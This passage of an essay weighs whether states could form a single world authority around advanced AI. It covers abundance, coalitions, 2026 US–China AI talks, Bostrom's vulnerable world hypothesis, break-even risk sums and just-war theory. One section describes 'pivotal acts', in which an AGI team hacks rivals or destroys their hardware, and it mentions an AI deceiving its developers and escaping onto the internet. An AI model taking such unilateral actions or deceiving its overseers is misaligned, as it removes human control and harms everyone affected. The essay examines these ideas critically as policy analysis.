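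Bostrom similarly argues that if the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one galaxy for each person alive, and most people would rather be certain of one galaxy than have a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion of them. The more people a project includes, the smaller the share its members must give up to include everyone else. If members made up 90 per cent of humanity, they could bring in the rest by giving up at most a tenth of what they had. Knowledge is even easier to share. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific results, which it could give to one more country at almost no cost.

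But people also care about rank, and two people can't both be the richest in the world, however much the economy grows. Bostrom adds that extra wealth might matter more than it does today. A billionaire doesn't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, but a digital mind might be able to buy a longer life or greater intelligence with every additional computer.

Security is harder to share than wealth because it depends on what others have. If two rivals each build ten times as many missiles, neither is ten times safer. Suppose each power in the example still cares about wealth but also counts supremacy as ten steps up and subordination as ten steps down. It would then gain by fighting if its chance of winning was above 58 per cent. Without any growth the threshold would be 52 per cent, so abundance makes little difference in this case.

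Control is difficult to divide. States can take turns or vote, but whoever holds control at a given time may refuse to give it up. Shares of wealth would also last only as long as whoever held control respected them. Abundance would let a singleton treat everyone well while giving up little, and could make submission look less terrible than it has in the past, but it would not force the singleton to be generous.

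The best time for a deal may be before anyone knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China agree in advance to share some future resources, while each still fears that the other might dominate. Bostrom gives the same reason for starting early, because the leader becomes less interested in sharing as it gets closer to superintelligence. He also thinks governments may wait, since few will negotiate seriously over superintelligence until they can see how someone might build it. By then, they may also be able to see who is ahead.

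### Benefits for joiners, isolation for the rest

A leading coalition could also form first and then bring in the rest of the world on its own terms. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* urges democracies to follow such a plan, which it calls an "entente strategy". They would seek military superiority through AI, secure the chip supply and restrict their adversaries' access to it. They would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Their worst adversaries would grow more isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain as everyone else.

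Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since published a more limited plan. *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. The lead would attract partners, who would strengthen it. The United States could then use its lead to get China to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

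Anthropic does not propose a common government. It describes a contest without a finish line and says it hopes for peaceful relations with China. Still, a self-reinforcing American lead might keep growing, and Chinese leaders could not be sure that Americans wanted that lead only for bargaining.

The two approaches also differ on when to negotiate. Anthropic thinks talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. That may be right if the aim is to persuade China to adopt particular safety measures. But it looks wrong if the aim is an agreement to share power, because a country that is far ahead gives up more by sharing, and the country behind has more reason to doubt that the leader will share.

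#### When an offer becomes coercion

The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by comparing what happens to people who refuse a proposal with what would have happened to them without it. Suppose a country's position is worth 100 today and joining the coalition would raise it to 150. If refusing leaves it at 100, the coalition has made an offer. If the coalition would respond to refusal by cutting off goods the country used to buy, leaving it at 60, the coalition has combined an offer with a threat.

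Advanced AI makes the comparison harder. A country that refused might keep its 100 while the coalition grew from 1,000 to 100,000. Nobody would have taken anything from the country, but it might no longer be able to defend itself. Whether this is coercion depends on whether the coalition would use its strength against the country, which must decide whether to join before it can find out.

Forethought's project would be partly coercive if a state consents freely only when it could refuse and carry on much as before. Excluding a country from AI-related trade might be a mild penalty at first, but it would become a nearly complete embargo once AI designed or made most goods.

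The multi-sovereign proposal could start with a small group of European states, which would announce in advance what kinds of AI development they considered intolerable. If the leading states refused to cooperate, the group would escalate from trade restrictions to sabotage and then to missile strikes on data centres. The group would aim to form a union that benefited everyone, but the leading states would be joining under threat of attack.

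Isolating a country can also cause a war, even without any threat of force. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil to stop its expansion in Asia. Japan attacked that December, while it still had enough fuel to fight. A coalition that denied a nuclear power technology its economy depended on would be taking a similar risk, although nuclear weapons would make both sides more cautious. The coalition could lower the risk by leaving outsiders their existing trade and withholding only new benefits, but this would weaken the pressure to join and make the coalition less likely to include everyone.

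### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

The American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. At their first meeting, in Beijing in May, they discussed AI safeguards but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

In September the United States and China held their first AI dialogue, even though Trump was publicly rejecting safeguards (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Fortune, 2026). At the White House that month, Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026). China's account of the talks mentioned continuing the dialogue and working together to prevent misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

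Reports differ on how much the September summit achieved. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes an agreement to create the channel. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed only to continue the dialogue and discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents. It also quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

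The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

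The White House had said in September that the leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". BigGo Finance reports that in Shenzhen they discussed superintelligence without discussing a definition. A treaty limiting superintelligence would need a definition, because inspectors must know which systems to look for. The United States had also tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, so it was trying to preserve its lead while discussing common rules.

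An incident channel would not solve a commitment problem, but it could still prevent a war. If an AI system damaged a power grid by accident, or an intelligence report wrongly claimed that a rival was about to disarm the country, officials could ask the other government before they acted.

None of these agreements lets China or the United States inspect the other's data centres, or limits the size of a training run. To implement Forethought's design, the two countries would have to accept inspections, restrict their own companies, share control of the computers and obey votes they lost. A union that included Russia, India and the other nuclear powers would need the same from each of them.

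Judging by the Cold War, the early steps could take decades. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might be mistaken for an attack, which is probably the closest precedent for the incident channel. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. A treaty that let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile bases was signed in 1987, 24 years after the hotline was set up. Neither country ever put its missiles under a common command.

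## Whether the danger of the transition could be worth running

If states need a century to unite by consent, a catastrophe might come first, so someone could argue for a faster and more dangerous route. A divided world runs some risk of catastrophe every year, and over a long enough time those risks together exceed the risk of one dangerous transition that ends them. Bertrand Russell was willing, for this kind of reason, to threaten the Soviet Union with war while only the West had the bomb.

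### The vulnerable world hypothesis

One argument that the danger could be worth running draws its premises from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Physicists in the 1930s would have drawn a black ball if they had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

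The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this phrase for a world in which states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

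A black ball might let small groups destroy cities, or give many people a reason to do something slightly harmful whose combined effects are disastrous, as a much worse version of global warming would. It might be an experiment that everyone thought safe but that goes wrong. It might also be a weapon that gives great powers a strong reason to strike first. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could easily track the other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch. Whoever attacked first would have survived more or less unharmed, so fear of being attacked first could have been enough to start a war.

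A singleton could deal with the last of these by forbidding states to keep such weapons. It would help much less against an accident that its own scientists had not foreseen. It would also need extremely effective policing to stop small groups. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and calculates that at $140 per person a year it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. A singleton that left people mostly alone might therefore leave much of the danger in place.

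Advanced AI complicates the argument, because a technology that offered one state a decisive advantage would be a black ball of the kind that rewards striking first. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligence could make a leading developer choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead. In that case, the contest to form a singleton would be a large part of the danger the singleton was supposed to remove.

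Bostrom writes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, but he does not recommend this. He warns again that a bad world government might be permanent, says little about how hard a singleton would be to create, and does not say whether one would be desirable overall.

Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball is in sight. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Negotiations can drag on until a country that had agreed changes its mind, while a new technology might leave only days to respond. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns that relying too much on governance could do harm.

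### The break-even risk

Suppose a divided world has a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and a singleton would cut it to 0.02 per cent. The chances of getting through 200 years are

0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 67 per cent and 0.9998²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

If *x* is the chance that the transition itself causes a catastrophe, the attempt improves the odds of survival when

(1 − *x*) × 0.96 > 0.67,

which is true for any *x* below about 30 per cent. On these figures, humanity should accept odds worse than one in four of a catastrophe now to be rid of the yearly risk.

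That limit holds only if every attempt either causes a catastrophe or produces a singleton. An attempt could also fail and leave the world as divided as before. If half of the attempts that avoid catastrophe fail in this way, the chance of surviving the 200 years after such an attempt is midway between 67 and 96 per cent, or about 82 per cent, and the limit falls to 18 per cent.

A singleton might also be a permanent tyranny. If one in five singletons would be as bad as a catastrophe, the highest acceptable risk from the transition falls to 7 per cent. If more than about three in ten would be, trying to form one isn't worthwhile even if the transition is perfectly safe.

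Waiting may also give a better than 67 per cent chance of survival, because states might still unite peacefully. Suppose there is an even chance that they do so after 50 years, at no risk, and that a failed attempt to force them to unite would destroy that chance. Waiting then gives a 77 per cent chance of survival.

| Assumptions | Chance of a good outcome without an attempt | Chance of a good outcome if an attempt avoids catastrophe | Highest transition risk worth accepting |
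|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt always produces a good singleton | 67% | 96% | 30% |
| It does so half the time | 67% | 82% | 18% |
| Half the time, and one singleton in five is a tyranny | 67% | 72% | 7% |
| Half the time, with no tyrannies, but waiting might bring a peaceful union | 77% | 82% | 5% |
| Half the time, with both the tyrannies and the possible union | 77% | 72% | None |

The answer depends heavily on the yearly rates, which are guesses. If the risk in the divided world is 0.05 per cent a year, the first limit falls from 30 per cent to 6 per cent. If it is 1 per cent a year, the limit rises to 86 per cent. Experts disagree by at least that much about the risk of nuclear war. Bostrom cites President Kennedy's view that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of causing a nuclear war, but also cites scholars who think the probability of such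 a war has always been very low. The figure for the singleton is even more speculative, since there has never been a singleton. If a singleton only halved the yearly risk, from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the first limit would be 18 per cent.

The choice of 200 years matters as much. The limit is about 9 per cent over 50 years and 84 per cent over 1,000. A long period makes the attempt look better only if the divided world stays dangerous throughout. Bostrom points out that a vulnerability can end when someone invents a protection against it. If that happened after 50 years, the limit would stay at about 9 per cent for any longer period.

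People alive today might reasonably set a lower limit than their descendants would. The current generation would bear the risk of catastrophe, while most of the benefit would go to people born much later. The sum treats every catastrophe as equally bad, but a war fought with superintelligent weapons might kill far more people than the disasters the singleton was meant to prevent. The limit would then have to be lower still.

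### Who decides, and what the rivals do

A government considering the attempt would not be a neutral judge, and it could disagree with a rival about whether to go ahead even if they agreed on every probability. Suppose it values surviving at the head of a singleton a quarter more than surviving in a divided world. In the simplest case, the highest transition risk it would accept rises from 30 to 44 per cent. A rival that valued survival as a subject at only 60 per cent of survival as an independent state would reject the attempt even if the transition carried no risk.

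Even well-meaning governments could misjudge the odds. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several actors share a goal but judge the evidence differently, and any one of them can act alone. The most optimistic then acts for everybody. If nine governments could each make a bid for supremacy, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it was worthwhile, the chance of at least one mistaken bid would be

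1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37 per cent.

If five of the nine had to agree, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of a bad attempt would be about one in 30,000. Real governments' mistakes would not be independent, because governments read each other's reports and share many prejudices. Having to persuade others would still stop many bad attempts, although it might also stop a good one.

Fear of a rival makes careful judgement harder. Before the first atomic test, American physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculation had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life on Earth, and that another ten years' work could have resolved the uncertainty. American leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead because Hitler might not have waited. A government that believed somebody would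 soon form a singleton anyway could reason the same way about a much larger risk.

The sum also uses a fixed transition risk, although rivals would respond to the government's decision and so change that risk. If a plan to seek supremacy doubled the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.4 per cent during 20 years of preparation, it would reduce the chance of getting through those years by about 4 percentage points. The world would have run this extra risk even if the government then abandoned the plan. In the fourth row of the table, it would use up most of the acceptable risk before the attempt began.

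### The dispute over pivotal acts

People who worry about uncontrolled AI have debated a similar plan for a company. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, criticises the idea that the first team to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. The team might hack its competitors, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or threaten them until they stopped. A team that could do this to every company and government would already have much of a singleton's power.

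Critch accepts two of the premises behind the plan. AGI could cause human extinction, and if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, somebody will probably build an unsafe one. But Critch doesn't think it follows that the first team has to stop the other projects itself. Well before it had AGI, the team could show its new capabilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

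Critch thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. Other companies would hear of the plan, partly from staff who changed jobs, and would race harder and take more risks because they feared for their property and even their safety. The team planning the act would have to recruit people who were comfortable with attacking outsiders, and those people might distrust each other too. If the team ever got a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. The AI might also be deceiving them when it offered to carry out the attack.

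Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, but objects to AGI developers planning to do it. Such an emergency might be an AI escaping onto the internet or an irresponsible country developing AGI unsafely. A second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many states and companies could each build part of an "AI immune system", with much better computer security and a network of devices that could disable any machine running a rogue AI. No single institution would then change the whole world at once.

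Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and the best-known defender of pivotal acts, had already argued that nothing gentle would work, and that anything powerful enough to stop every other AGI project would be too powerful for weakness to make it safe. His example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He chose a frightening example to be frank about what stopping AGI would involve. He thinks Critch's version sounds milder only because it is vague, and in a comment on the second essay he asks who would control the immune system, how it would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence its owners would use against countries that refused.

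Yudkowsky is right that any system covering the whole world must either persuade or force the countries that refuse to join, and spreading the work among many institutions doesn't change that. A project that rules out force is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but that doesn't make the world less likely to suffer one. If the only alternative to a pivotal act really were extinction, the harm done by planning the act would be small in comparison.

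But that is a strong condition. Critch often heard the case for pivotal acts from people close to the effective altruism movement, but wrote that the leading AI companies did not seem to accept it. Under Critch's approach, a team that did accept it would first have to convince someone else. One critic of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* conceded about a year later that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development, though none had banned it. The argument against planning such an act is stronger for a state than for a company, because a state's rivals can respond with nuclear weapons as well as by racing harder.

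### Whether a preventive attack could be just

Even an attempt with favourable odds might be wrong, because it could mean killing people who have done nothing to deserve it. Both sides would probably claim to be acting in self-defence, the would-be singleton against future catastrophes and its rivals against their own subordination.

The United Nations Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, writes that nobody seriously disputes that preventive war is illegal. Most authorities make an exception for preventive wars that the Security Council authorises.

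Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a state may strike a little before an attack is imminent. Its enemy must clearly intend to injure it and be actively preparing to do so, and waiting must greatly increase the danger. Walzer's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops near the border, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and its president had said that if war came, the goal would be Israel's destruction. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to start the war, but thinks Israel could not safely wait.

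Walzer holds that a rival's growing power does not justify attacking it. The preparations of an ordinary arms race also do not, unless they break a limit that the states have agreed on, openly or tacitly. China therefore could not justly attack the United States merely for having better AI. It would have a stronger case if the United States broke a treaty on AI, built weapons able to disarm China, and announced that it meant to rule. By this test, a leading state that avoided such announcements could reach supremacy without ever giving its rivals a just cause for war, which they would find very hard to accept.

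McMahan thinks preventive war can be just in principle. He imagines a patient who will soon be temporarily paralysed, and whose enemy has a detailed plan to kill him while he can't move. The police don't believe the patient, and he has nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks it is permissible for the patient to kill the enemy first. States seldom have evidence as good as the patient's, and citizens of most countries believe that any threat they face is unjust and any threat they pose is just. If governments accepted preventive war, they would use it to excuse unnecessary wars.

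McMahan also asks what the targets have done to make themselves liable to attack. This question is a serious problem for the break-even argument, in which a divided world is dangerous because many independent states exist, not because of anything a particular state has done. A country that had threatened nobody could become a target simply for refusing to give up its independence. The patient in McMahan's example may kill the man who plans to murder him, but not a stranger whose death would make the hospital safer.

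David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) argues for a similar limit on different grounds. Luban judges a rule by what would happen if states in general followed it, and concludes that a general permission for preventive war would justify too many wars. In Luban's view, a threat to a country's hopes of a higher standard of living does not justify preventive war, and neither does a threat whose seriousness has nothing to do with the target's deliberate actions. This rules out attacking a state because it is outgrowing everyone else. Luban accepts a narrower doctrine aimed at rogue states, and Henry Shue (2005) reads the article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy. The United States and China could each call the other a rogue, so the narrower doctrine would restrain them only if someone else decided which states it covered.

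Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane try to provide such a judge. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they start from the human rights of everyone, including people outside the attacking country, and argue that preventive force is justifiable only under rules that hold governments accountable for it. A state that wanted to attack would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body examine the facts after the attack. The attacker would face penalties if that body found the attack unjustified, and the states that had opposed the attack would face them if it found the attack necessary.

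A powerful state could place assets in escrow before it attacked, to make sure that it paid. If a veto blocked the Security Council, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own rules of accountability. Buchanan and Keohane thought that the failure to find the weapons cited to justify invading Iraq strengthened the case for such rules.

Their scheme would suit a strike on a small country's weapons programme better than a bid for supremacy. The states most likely to make such a bid have vetoes on the Security Council. A coalition of democracies could hardly be impartial if its leading member were seeking supremacy, and China would have no reason to accept its verdict.

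The review afterwards would be weaker still. If the attempt failed, the reviewers might have to work in the aftermath of a nuclear war. If it succeeded, they would have to judge a state that could take back its escrowed assets and dismiss the reviewers. The scheme could constrain such a state only before it attacked, when other countries could still refuse permission and their refusal could affect what it did.
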